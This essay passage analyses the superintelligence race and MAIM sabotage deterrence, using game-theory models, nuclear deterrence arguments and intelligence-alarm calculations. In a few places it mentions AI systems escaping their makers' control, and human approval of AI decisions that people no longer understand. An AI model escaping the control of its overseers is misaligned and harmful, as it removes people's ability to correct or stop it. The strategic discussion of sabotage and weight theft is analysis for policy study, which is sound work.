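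Both companies are measuring themselves. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that the staff surveys about AI's usefulness in an earlier Anthropic risk report are hard to calibrate. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer, and that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

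Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", in which it keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They base their analysis on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Each improvement in efficiency affects later ones in two ways. It makes them easier or harder to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps to find them.

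Economists measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in an input. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(efficiency → new improvements) + (efficiency → capabilities) × (capabilities → new improvements) > 1,

where each arrow stands for an elasticity. Suppose the total is 1.1. Doubling efficiency then multiplies the flow of new improvements by about 2.14, so the growth rate rises. If the total is 0.8, the flow is multiplied by only 1.74 and growth slows down. Studies of software and AI algorithms put the first term alone below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. Everything therefore depends on how much more capable AI adds.

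Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the gain since coding agents appeared at roughly 9 per cent per point, though it has been rising. This figure is based on how much help AI engineers report getting, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of less than double speed.

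Failing the test doesn't rule out a large lead, since progress can still speed up while companies keep buying chips. Even passing it wouldn't guarantee dominance, because a leader could get much better at designing AI models without getting much better at designing submarines. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy.

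### How far behind is China?

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts China about six months behind the United States as of 2025. With a six-month lead, the leader in the example above would need a tenfold speed-up to open a sixty-month gap.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 in March 2026 on the Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The best models from two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored 1,449 and 1,424. The scores work roughly like chess ratings, so the 54-point gap between Anthropic and Alibaba means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time. This gap is small, but it measures only which answers people prefer. It could hide a larger gap in the ability to do AI research, where a lead would compound.

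China could also catch up by stealing the weights of an American model, which Wildeford and Delaney think it could very likely do if it wanted to. A successful theft would close the gap that day. Keeping it closed would depend on chips, because running thousands of AI researchers and testing their ideas takes a great deal of computing power. Delaney warns that China may have too little computing power to compete even with the same models.

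Suppose a rival steals the leader's model, but the leader's chips let it advance at ten times today's pace while the rival's allow only five. The gap between them would grow each month by five months of progress at today's pace, reaching sixty months after a year. If the rival stole the leader's latest model every three months, the gap would never exceed fifteen months. Chip controls and better security against theft would both widen the gap, giving the rival more reason to fear the leader.

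A commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, since it narrows the capability gap between the two states. The commenter also responds to their claim that there might never be a large gap, arguing that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability once development accelerates. Both sides agree that the size of the capability gap matters most, but they disagree mostly about how fast the leader will move and whether its rival can keep copying its work.

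### What an attacker would have to do to a nuclear power

A state with even a very large lead in AI would still have to convert it into power over other countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines decisive strategic advantage demandingly, as the ability to secure the outcomes a state wants by every means of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level.

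The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will let one state dominate the others. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of the United States', yet is fairly safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a conflict between great powers. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which the side that cares more can keep raising the risk of nuclear war. If Fearon is right, AI could make the leading state several times richer without letting it take over China or Russia.

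To escape this, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, cut those weapons off from their commanders, or intercept them in flight. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed each option with Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

**Finding and destroying the weapons.** Submarines are the hardest targets. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar is almost useless under water. Sound travels further, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are very quiet. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Mobile missile launchers on land are more exposed. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker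 needs to search by orders of magnitude, because finding the launchers means spotting patterns in a large stock of satellite images. The defender can again respond cheaply, by hiding roads under netting, building decoys or making its launchers drive faster.

**Disabling the command network.** A cyberattack could reach systems buried too deep to bomb. Fearon's chapter recommends a much stricter physical separation between those systems and outside networks. It also points out that the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even if their command networks fail.

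To intercept a rival's missiles, defences would have to cope with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if they did, the rival could deliver its nuclear weapons by other means. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon also imagines states smuggling small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

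Each of these tasks is difficult, and an attacker would have to succeed at nearly all the necessary steps at once. If it has to destroy 100 targets and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each target. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. In practice, one hack might disable many weapons, or the attacker might fail to disable any of them because of one mistaken assumption.

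An attack that destroyed almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons could still end in catastrophe. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. The written summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, argues that if just 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could inflict vast damage on the United States. If a government thought retaliation would be fifty times as bad as dominance would be good, it should attack only if it was more than 98 per cent sure of success. It would struggle to be that sure, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack against the real target. Even if an AI system reported that it had located every Chinese weapon, a president would have to decide whether to believe it.

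This argument seems strong against planning on a successful first strike, but weaker against the possibility of dominance. The argument assumes that rivals have time to adapt.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes the opposing case, arguing that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A leader could then build sensors, interceptors and weapons much faster than a rival with weaker AI could build countermeasures. Suppose finding and destroying one launcher costs the leader twenty times as much as a decoy costs the rival. The rival can easily afford to keep hiding its launchers. But if the leader's costs fall tenfold and the rival's don't, the ratio drops to two, and a leader with a much larger economy might outspend the rival.

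Factories take time to build, however, and other countries can see them. Fearon's chapter stresses that even if AI produces a brilliant design overnight, turning it into a working weapon takes many decisions about production and organization. Winter-Levy expects rivals to notice if a state fills the ocean with sensors. He worries more about a sudden improvement in analysing data a state has already collected, because other countries might not know about the improvement. That could leave their mobile launchers exposed for a while, though not their submarines. The attacker would also have to dominate more than one rival. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, defines success as disabling the nuclear arsenals of all other states at the same time.

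No argument of this kind can rule out a capability that nobody has thought of. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of a country's missiles. But he objects that if we let ourselves imagine any power that physics permits, we can't make policy, because there would be infinitely many threats and no defence against them. That is reasonable advice for a government, but it doesn't show that such capabilities are impossible.

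### Fear without dominance

A state could attack a rival because it wrongly believes that superintelligence would make the rival dominant. The introduction to Kreps and colleagues' collection credits the RAND researcher Karl Mueller with the point that governments may act to prevent a disarming strike they fear, even if such a strike is technically unrealistic. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, concludes that AI's effect on strategic stability will fundamentally depend on whether states can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Governments' beliefs about that ability may matter as much as the ability itself.

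Patell and Guest identify three things a rival may doubt: that decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose a rival puts the chance of the first at 30 per cent, the chance of the second given the first at 50 per cent, and the chance of the third given both at 40 per cent. The overall danger is then 6 per cent. If losing its independence would be twenty times as bad as the consequences of successful sabotage, the flip point is 5 per cent, so the rival should attack. Lowering the last estimate from 40 to 30 per cent reduces the danger to 4.5 per cent and reverses the decision. The leader could try to lower that estimate with promises of restraint, if it could make them believable.

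The example also shows why Fearon's argument isn't conclusive. A government could think he was probably right and still find a small chance of subjugation intolerable. A nuclear deterrent also works only against other governments and offers no protection from an AI that has escaped its makers' control, which is the other main reason for sabotage.

On the other hand, the rival may not be frightened enough. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. He notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even if excellent spies told Beijing what American laboratories were building, it might not understand the implications.

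Instead of resorting to sabotage, a frightened rival could also make its nuclear forces harder to destroy. Quieter submarines and better decoys would make it safer without threatening anyone's data centres. Other measures would be more dangerous. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told Rodriguez that AI could push states into arms races, riskier nuclear postures and much shorter decision times even if deterrence survived. A government that expected to lose its missiles in a first strike might plan to launch them at the first warning, leaving itself only minutes to check whether the warning was false.

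## When is a threat of sabotage worth carrying out, and worth heeding?

A rival that fears domination still has to decide whether sabotage would leave it better off, and the leader has to decide whether racing would be worthwhile despite the sabotage. The rival may be willing to attack a project that the leader would pursue anyway, or it may find that an attack severe enough to make the leader stop is too dangerous to launch.

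The earlier two-move game assumed that sabotage always works. A more realistic version adds a third move, decided by chance. The leader first chooses whether to race. If it races, the rival chooses whether to sabotage the project. If the rival does, chance determines whether the project survives and whether a war follows. The model is illustrative, and its starting values are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

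| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an undisturbed project brings dominance | 0.5 |
| s | Chance that sabotage stops the project | 0.6 |
| e | Chance that sabotage leads to war | 0.05 |
| L | Rival's loss if the leader dominates it | 100 |
| G | Leader's gain from dominance | 60 |
| W | Each side's loss from war | 200 |
| c | Saboteur's cost of carrying out the operation | 2 |
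| K | Leader's loss if sabotage destroys the project | 10 |

A rival that does nothing expects to lose p·L. If it attacks, the project survives with probability 1 − s, so the rival expects to lose (1 − s)·p·L, plus e·W from the risk of war and c for the operation. Attacking is therefore better when

s·p·L > e·W + c.

If the leader holds back, it scores 0. If it races and expects sabotage, it wins G with probability (1 − s)·p, but it risks losing the project and fighting a war. It still races when

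(1 − s)·p·G > s·K + e·W.

The threat is credible if the rival's condition holds, and it is effective if the leader's condition fails. Deterrence needs both.

| s | e | p | Rival's benefit and cost from sabotage | Leader's gain and loss from racing under sabotage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 30 against 12 | 12 against 16 | Leader holds back |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 against 12 | 18 against 14 | Rival attacks, leader races anyway |
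| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 20 against 22 | 18 against 24 | Rival stays its hand, leader races unopposed |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 42 against 12 | 16.8 against 16 | Rival attacks, leader races anyway |

With the starting values, the leader holds back. If the chance of successful sabotage drops to 40 per cent, the rival still attacks, but the project survives often enough that the leader does better by racing than by holding back. The attack cuts the leader's chance of dominance from 50 to 30 per cent, but it also exposes both sides to a risk of war that they would have avoided if the leader had held back.

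If the chance of war then doubles to 10 per cent, the leader would give way if it expected an attack. But the rival would not attack, because it would lose 22 to prevent a loss of 20.

The last row raises the chance of dominance from 50 to 70 per cent and keeps the other starting values. The rival now has even more reason to attack, but the threat no longer deters the leader, because a project that survives sabotage is also worth more to the leader. The threat stops deterring when the chance of dominance rises above two-thirds.

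### Thresholds for success and war

With the other starting values unchanged, the rival attacks if sabotage has more than a 24 per cent chance of working, but the leader gives way only if that chance is above 50 per cent. Between those figures, the race and the sabotage both go ahead. Showing that states have a motive to sabotage one another is therefore not enough to make the case for MAIM, which also depends on the harder claim that the threat would make the leader give way.

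The risk of war can help deterrence by making the leader heed the threat of sabotage, or hurt it by making the rival afraid to attack. When sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of success, the leader ignores the threat if the risk of war is below 3 per cent, and the rival is too frightened to attack if the risk is above 14 per cent. When the chance of success is 40 per cent, deterrence works only if the risk of war is between 7 and 9 per cent. When the chance of success is below about 36 per cent, deterrence fails whatever the risk of war, because any risk large enough to stop the leader would also stop the rival from attacking.

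No government could control the risk of war to within two percentage points. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its forces, and that both sides might fight because each expected to win. Expert opinion offers little guidance, since Patell and Guest find that writers differ dramatically over how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues rating it most likely and Burdette and colleagues least likely.

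Treating war as a matter of chance also hides the leader's decision about whether to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. A commenter who defends MAIM below their article calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. With the starting values, the leader would have to persuade the rival that the risk of war was above 14 per cent to deter the attack. A half-believed threat that raised the risk from 5 to 10 per cent would leave the attack worthwhile for the rival and make racing worse for the leader.

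As Wildeford and Delaney point out, the United States has already made a threat of this kind. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, it said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the threat of a nuclear response to cyberattacks as evidence that deterrence can work without a precise red line, since no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if fear of nuclear war keeps Beijing from attacking the grid, it may also keep Beijing from sabotaging a data centre.

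A rival that thought war much worse than domination might not attack even if it considered war unlikely. At a 5 per cent risk of war, the rival in the example would not attack if it expected to lose more than 560 from war, which is 5.6 times its loss from domination. At a 1 per cent risk, the loss from war would have to be more than 28 times the loss from domination.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will adapt as national security officials grasp the danger. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to prepare, because their job already includes spying on rivals and planning disruption. The tools will therefore probably exist, but using them is a bigger decision that falls to political leaders. In the model, though, disapproval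 alone prevents the attack only if it raises the saboteur's cost from 2 to 20.

The example has so far assumed that the leader is certain the rival will follow through. If the leader is unsure, it has to weigh a loss of 4 from racing under sabotage against a gain of 30 from racing unopposed, so it should hold back only if it is at least 88 per cent sure that the attack will come. Wildeford and Delaney worry that Washington might mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff, and in this example the leader would race even with modest doubt about the threat.

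### Seven conditions

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis compiles a checklist of seven conditions from established work on deterrence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. The seven conditions fit the model as follows.

| Condition | Counterpart in the model |
|---|---|
| The leader cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Assumed |
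| The rival can monitor the red line | Assumed |
| The rival can communicate the red line clearly | Assumed |
| The rival's capability is credible | The leader believes that s is high |
| The rival's will is credible | s·p·L > e·W + c |
| The threatened cost outweighs the potential gains | (1 − s)·p·G < s·K + e·W |
| The leader responds to costs and benefits | The leader acts on its own condition |

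The first three assumptions are generous to deterrence. Abecassis considers the lack of clear, monitorable red lines the main flaw in MAIM. If he is right, deterrence could fail even with numbers that make it work in the model.

His checklist treats the rival's capability and the size of the threatened loss as separate conditions, but both depend on how well sabotage works. Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays and extra costs but not to guarantee failure. He doubts that a delay would deter a state that sees superintelligence as its path to permanent security. In the model, a leader that valued dominance at more than 80, instead of 60, would race even at the starting odds.

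Convincing governments that superintelligence will be very powerful therefore has a mixed effect on deterrence, because it makes the rival readier to attack but the leader less willing to stop. Convincing them that superintelligence might escape its makers' control strengthens both the rival's reason to attack and the leader's reason to stop. Suppose dominance has a 70 per cent chance, as in the last row of the four cases, but an undisturbed project also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 100. The rival's benefit from sabotage rises from 42 to 45. The leader's expected gain from racing falls from 16.8 to 14.8, which is less than its expected loss of 16, so it holds back. With these figures, any chance of disaster above 2 per cent is enough to make the leader hold back.

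Shared fear of an accident therefore makes a threat of sabotage both more credible and more effective. Sabotage also helps with the problem Tan identified, that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger from a rival. In the simplified version of his model, with equal risks and a rival certain to deploy, moving first was worth −120 and waiting −200. Before counting the cost of the attack and the risk of war, waiting would be better if sabotage had more than a 40 per cent chance of stopping the rival.

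The last condition on the checklist doesn't require perfect rationality. Abecassis notes that a cautious government might hold back even when the average outcome favours racing. When sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of success, the leader's expected gain from racing is 18 and its expected loss is 14, so it would hold back if it gave losses 30 per cent more weight than gains.

Caution might also keep the race going. Abecassis suggests that because private companies do the research, a government may think it safer to let them continue and fear that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. Deep uncertainty could make leaders careful, or it could lead them to assume the worst about an opponent and act first. We can't predict from deterrence theory which of these leaders in Washington or Beijing would do.

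### Denial, punishment and the ladder

In the starting example, racing is worth 30 to the leader without sabotage and −4 with it. Denial accounts for 24 points of that drop, because the leader has less chance of dominance and may lose its project. Denial alone would leave racing worth 6, so the race stops only because the risk of war takes away another 10.

A threat of denial may deter partly because the target fears escalation. With no risk of war, sabotage would need more than a 75 per cent chance of success to deter the leader, compared with 50 per cent when the risk of war is 5 per cent. Abecassis makes the same point without the numbers. Denial may not be enough if it can't make the leader's failure almost certain, although theorists often consider it more stable than punishment.

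A covert operation might have a 30 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of causing war. The rival would gain 15 and lose 4, so the threat is highly credible, but racing would still be worth 16 to the leader. An open attack, higher on the escalation ladder, might have an 80 per cent chance of success and a 25 per cent chance of causing war. Racing would be a very bad choice if that attack were certain to come, but the rival would gain 40 and lose 52 by carrying it out. The rival may therefore have no option that is both strong enough to deter the leader and safe enough to use.

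MAIM needs something in between, or a way to make threats from the upper rungs believable. Abecassis thinks climbing the ladder gradually might help, because each step shows determination and gives the leader a chance to back down. But it also warns the leader what to defend. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each side might strengthen its defences until no method works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that better surveillance may make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If the lower rungs stop working, the rival will have only the violent ones left.

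The rival could also threaten to punish the leader by attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI. When sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of success and war a 5 per cent chance, the leader is only 4 better off racing than not racing, so a guaranteed loss of 5 from punishment would make racing the worse choice. But the leader may well retaliate. If the punishment raised the chance of war by more than four percentage points, the rival would no longer want to carry it out.

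### If stopping costs as much as being stopped

The model assumes that the leader loses nothing by holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) dispute this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they object that halting AI development is essentially as bad for a state as suffering a maiming attack, because it loses the programme either way. A state that races might at least escape attack.

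Suppose stopping is worth −10 to the leader, the same as having its project destroyed. With the starting values, racing under sabotage is worth −4, so the leader does better by racing. To deter the leader, the rival would need a 75 per cent chance of success instead of 50 per cent. If there were no risk of war, even a 99 per cent chance wouldn't be enough, because racing would give the leader a small chance of keeping the project, which it would certainly lose by stopping.

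The objection doesn't require the losses to be equal. The leader will race if it would lose more than 4 by stopping, and the loss could be that large for several reasons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a president who negotiates under a Chinese threat may appear to be giving in to blackmail. The leader might also fear that the rival will race once it stops. If the United States would lose 100 under Chinese domination, a chance above 4 per cent would be enough. Deterrence therefore has to be mutual. The leader can safely hold back only if it can reliably stop the rival from overtaking it, by sabotage or other means.

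Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent a race. They want states to tie threats to especially risky methods, above all a fully automated AI research loop, so that a state determined to race chooses safer ones. This is a good reply because the leader doesn't have to give up its whole programme.

Suppose the leader has a slower method with only a 10 per cent chance of bringing dominance. With the starting values for sabotage and war, the rival would gain 6 by attacking it and lose 12, so it leaves the slower project alone. The leader then expects to gain 6, which is better than holding back and better than the 4 it would get from the fast method if sabotage had only a 40 per cent chance of success. The threat might therefore change how a state builds AI even when it can't make the state stop.

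The leader would then keep each project just below the level of risk the rival will tolerate. With the starting values, the rival tolerates any project with less than a 20 per cent chance of bringing dominance. Several such projects in a row could add up to a large risk without any one of them justifying an attack. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to trigger a response.

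Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state confirms its belligerent intentions if it hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate despite repeated warnings. This is less convincing, because a state that has just been told to expect sabotage has a reason to fortify its data centres even if it has no plan to dominate its rivals.

### Can anyone stop a project that can move and rebuild?

The chance that sabotage stops a project depends on how long the stop has to last. A developer that loses some training progress can resume from an earlier saved version of its model. Replacing a data centre takes longer. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

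Abecassis expects attacks on hardware to miss much of it, because the chips may be spread across different sites, designs and operators. He notes that even Stuxnet probably hit only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. He concludes that sabotage would probably only delay a project, but a delay might be enough for the rival if rebuilding takes longer than catching up. For example, a leader that is four months ahead and loses six falls two months behind.

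But if the leader delays the rival equally in response, its lead returns to four months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a reciprocal slowdown an advantage over racing. It helps people who want more time to make AI safe, but does much less for a rival that fears domination.

The leader might also rebuild after each attack, so the rival would have to keep attacking. If it needed four successful attacks, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four would succeed would be only 41 per cent. If each attack carried a 5 per cent risk of war, the total risk over four attacks would be almost 19 per cent. With the other starting values unchanged, the rival could expect to gain about 20 from the campaign and lose about 45. A rival that assumed one attack would be enough would expect to gain 40 and lose 12, so it would start a campaign that wasn't worth completing.

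The two sides also disagree about how many sites an attacker would have to disable. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The commenter who defended MAIM points to the small number of frontier data centres. Both could be right, because a rival trying to cripple a country's whole AI industry would face hundreds of targets, but one trying to stop a single automated research loop might face only a few, if it could identify them.

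Spreading a project across several sites doesn't automatically make it safer. Suppose an attack on any one site has an 80 per cent chance of disabling it, independently of attacks on the others.

| How the leader arranges its chips | Chance that sabotage stops the project |
|---|---|
| All at one site | 80% |
| Ten sites, needs at least six | 99% |
| Ten sites, needs at least three | 68% |
| Ten sites, needs only one | 11% |

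Dispersal makes the project easier to stop if it needs most of its chips to keep running, because the attacker only has to disable five of the ten sites. If one site is enough, dispersal protects the project very well. Its effect therefore depends mainly on how much computing power the dangerous stage of development needs. Barnett and Scher think large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, whereas a small amount of further training on an existing model might be very difficult to detect or prevent. If researchers learn to do more with fewer chips, s could fall even if nobody builds a bunker. Wildeford and Delaney expect advances in distributed computing to lower s too.

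Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. They add that protecting AI projects against every kind of sabotage would take enough time and effort to make a state less competitive. In the model, reducing the chance of successful sabotage from 60 to 40 per cent makes racing worthwhile for the leader. But if building the defences also cut the chance of dominance from 50 to below 39 per cent, the leader would still hold back.

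A leader that can harden its project further has a much stronger incentive to do so. Reducing an attack's chance of success from 60 to 40 per cent would be worth at most 4 to the leader, but reducing it below 24 per cent would be worth up to 30, because the rival would stop attacking. Modest hardening may therefore provoke an attack without preventing it. Very thorough hardening could remove the threat if the leader could finish the work in time.

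### What nuclear deterrence has that sabotage lacks

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does AI sabotage share it? |
|---|---|
| An unmistakable red line | No |
| Attacks that the other side can see coming | No |
| Certainty about who attacked | No |
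| An ability to retaliate that survives the first strike | Unclear |
| Near-certainty that the response will succeed | Unclear |
| Weapons that are hard to lose control of | Unclear |
| A shared understanding of the situation | No |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics shouldn't judge MAIM as if it depended on retaliation. The risk of disruption could deter a state even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They add that mutual assured destruction has lasted even though its assumptions haven't always fit reality. The commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article also suspects that their list reflects a misunderstanding, since the proposal concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI systems. Sabotaging one country's project wouldn't generally stop that country from sabotaging another's.

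These replies deal well with the need for a surviving ability to retaliate, but they don't address the chance of success, which matters for any threat to stop a project. Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is very uncertain, because the damage would be so great. If retaliation would do an attacker 10,000 units of harm and a successful first strike would gain it 100, even a 2 per cent chance of retaliation makes the expected loss larger than the expected gain. In the starting example for AI, by contrast, a fall in the chance of successful sabotage from 60 to 40 per cent is enough to restart the race.

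Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Each superpower could then wait through a crisis because its weapons would survive an attack, and striking first would achieve nothing. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes the project. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues add that a state which reached superintelligence quickly enough could block the attack. Both sides would have to watch each other constantly for the last safe moment to act.

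This pressure, whether from MAIM or the race itself, makes waiting risky. Suppose the rival is unsure about a project and waits until its estimate of the chance of dominance has risen from 50 to 70 per cent. If the leader has meanwhile reduced the chance of successful sabotage from 60 to 15 per cent, the benefit of attacking has fallen from 30 to 10.5, while the loss from attacking is still 12. Attacking is therefore no longer worthwhile, even though the rival has better evidence that the project is dangerous.

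## What can rivals know about each other's projects, and does knowing more help?

In the examples so far, the rival can tell when the leader is racing. A real government would have to decide what signs of racing to look for, then search for them in stolen documents and satellite photographs.

### Where to draw the line

A red line is an action that a state says or implies it will respond to. For superintelligence, the usual candidate is the automated AI research loop. Abecassis, of MIRI, quotes a post in which Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Hendrycks expected such a loop to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Drawing the line there makes sense because the loop is the most likely way for a small lead to become a large one, and because people would supervise least at that stage. It would still allow most AI work, including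 selling chatbots and using AI to help a company's researchers.

AI-assisted research turns into automated research gradually. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a data centre because that share rose by three percentage points. A company could also stay on the permitted side of the line indefinitely by having a person approve decisions they no longer understand.

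How well this salami slicing works depends on how much of the leader's progress an attack can undo. In the earlier example, the rival would lose 100 if the leader became dominant, sabotage had a 60 per cent chance of success, and attacking brought an expected loss of 12. Suppose the leader takes ten steps, each adding five percentage points to its chance of dominance. If sabotage can undo only the latest step, it reduces the rival's expected loss by 3, which is less than the 12 the rival would expect to lose by attacking. The rival therefore never attacks, and the leader reaches a 50 per cent chance of dominance. If sabotage sends the whole project back to the start, attacking becomes worthwhile at the fifth step. Salami slicing therefore works best against a rival that has weak means of sabotage or considers only the leader's most recent progress.

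Abecassis also objects that a line at the loop is drawn as late as possible. He considers moving it back to the abilities that would make a loop possible, but sees three problems. AI improves broadly, so a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be. And engineers often get more out of a model after training ends, by giving it better tools or further training. A foreign government reading the developers' messages will be even less sure than they are of what a model can do.

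He would rather draw the line at advanced chip manufacturing or at the concentration of chips in data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty of this kind. States would accept continuous on-site checks of how their declared chips were used, and would switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

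With a line like this, a rival can see the violation directly. A government that finds 100,000 undeclared chips doesn't have to guess what they are running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that new chips are also easy to track at the source. TSMC makes almost all the world's advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

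However, the line forbids, or at least delays, a great deal of harmless AI. A leader that has to give up most of its programme has less to lose by racing. If researchers keep learning to do more with fewer chips, the permitted number also has to keep falling, and smaller facilities are harder to find.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a precise line is necessary. They point out that laws using vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people, whereas tax law, which avoids such words, is particularly fragile. But they accept that a threat triggered by a term as empty as "AGI" wouldn't shape anyone's expectations. Governments could start with a rough line and clarify it in continuing talks. If the talks failed, the leader would learn from a mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

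Ambiguity about what will trigger an attack can deter, but it also causes accidents. Suppose the rival will attack at one of ten steps, the leader thinks each equally likely, and every safe step is worth 3 to the leader. If the leader would lose 20 in an attack, it should stop after three safe steps, because the fourth has a one in seven chance of triggering one. There is also a 30 per cent chance that one of the first three steps triggers an attack. A clear line at step six would have avoided that risk and allowed the leader five steps. If the leader would lose only 5 in an attack, it should continue for up to eight steps, so ambiguity restrains it less than a clear line that it took seriously.

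### How much should an alarm count?

Suppose the rival's intelligence service initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the leader has a forbidden project. Its sources raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if the project exists and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. When the alarm goes off, the chance that the project exists is only 47 per cent.

To see why, imagine 1,000 cases like this. In 100 of them there is a project, and the service catches 80. In the other 900 there is nothing to find, but 90 produce an alarm anyway. Only 80 of the 170 alarms are real. Bayes' rule is the general version of this calculation:

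chance of a project after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate],

where the prior is the chance the service gave before it had the evidence.

| Prior | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 82% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.5% |

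Reducing false alarms helps far more here than catching more projects. If the service caught every project but kept its 10 per cent rate of false alarms, there would still be only a 53 per cent chance that an alarm pointed to a real forbidden project. If forbidden projects are rare, the third row is the most worrying, because most alarms are then false even when the sources are fairly good.

The rival should attack if the alarm leaves a 47 per cent chance that the project exists. In the earlier example, the rival gained 30 from stopping a real project and lost 12 by attacking. It loses the 12 whether or not the project exists, because a government may go to war even over an attack on an innocent data centre. Attacking is therefore worthwhile above a 40 per cent chance, although at 47 per cent more than half of such attacks would hit a leader that had broken no rule. A lower prior could reverse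 the decision. An analyst who began with a prior of 7 per cent would put the chance after the same alarm at 38 per cent and advise against attacking.

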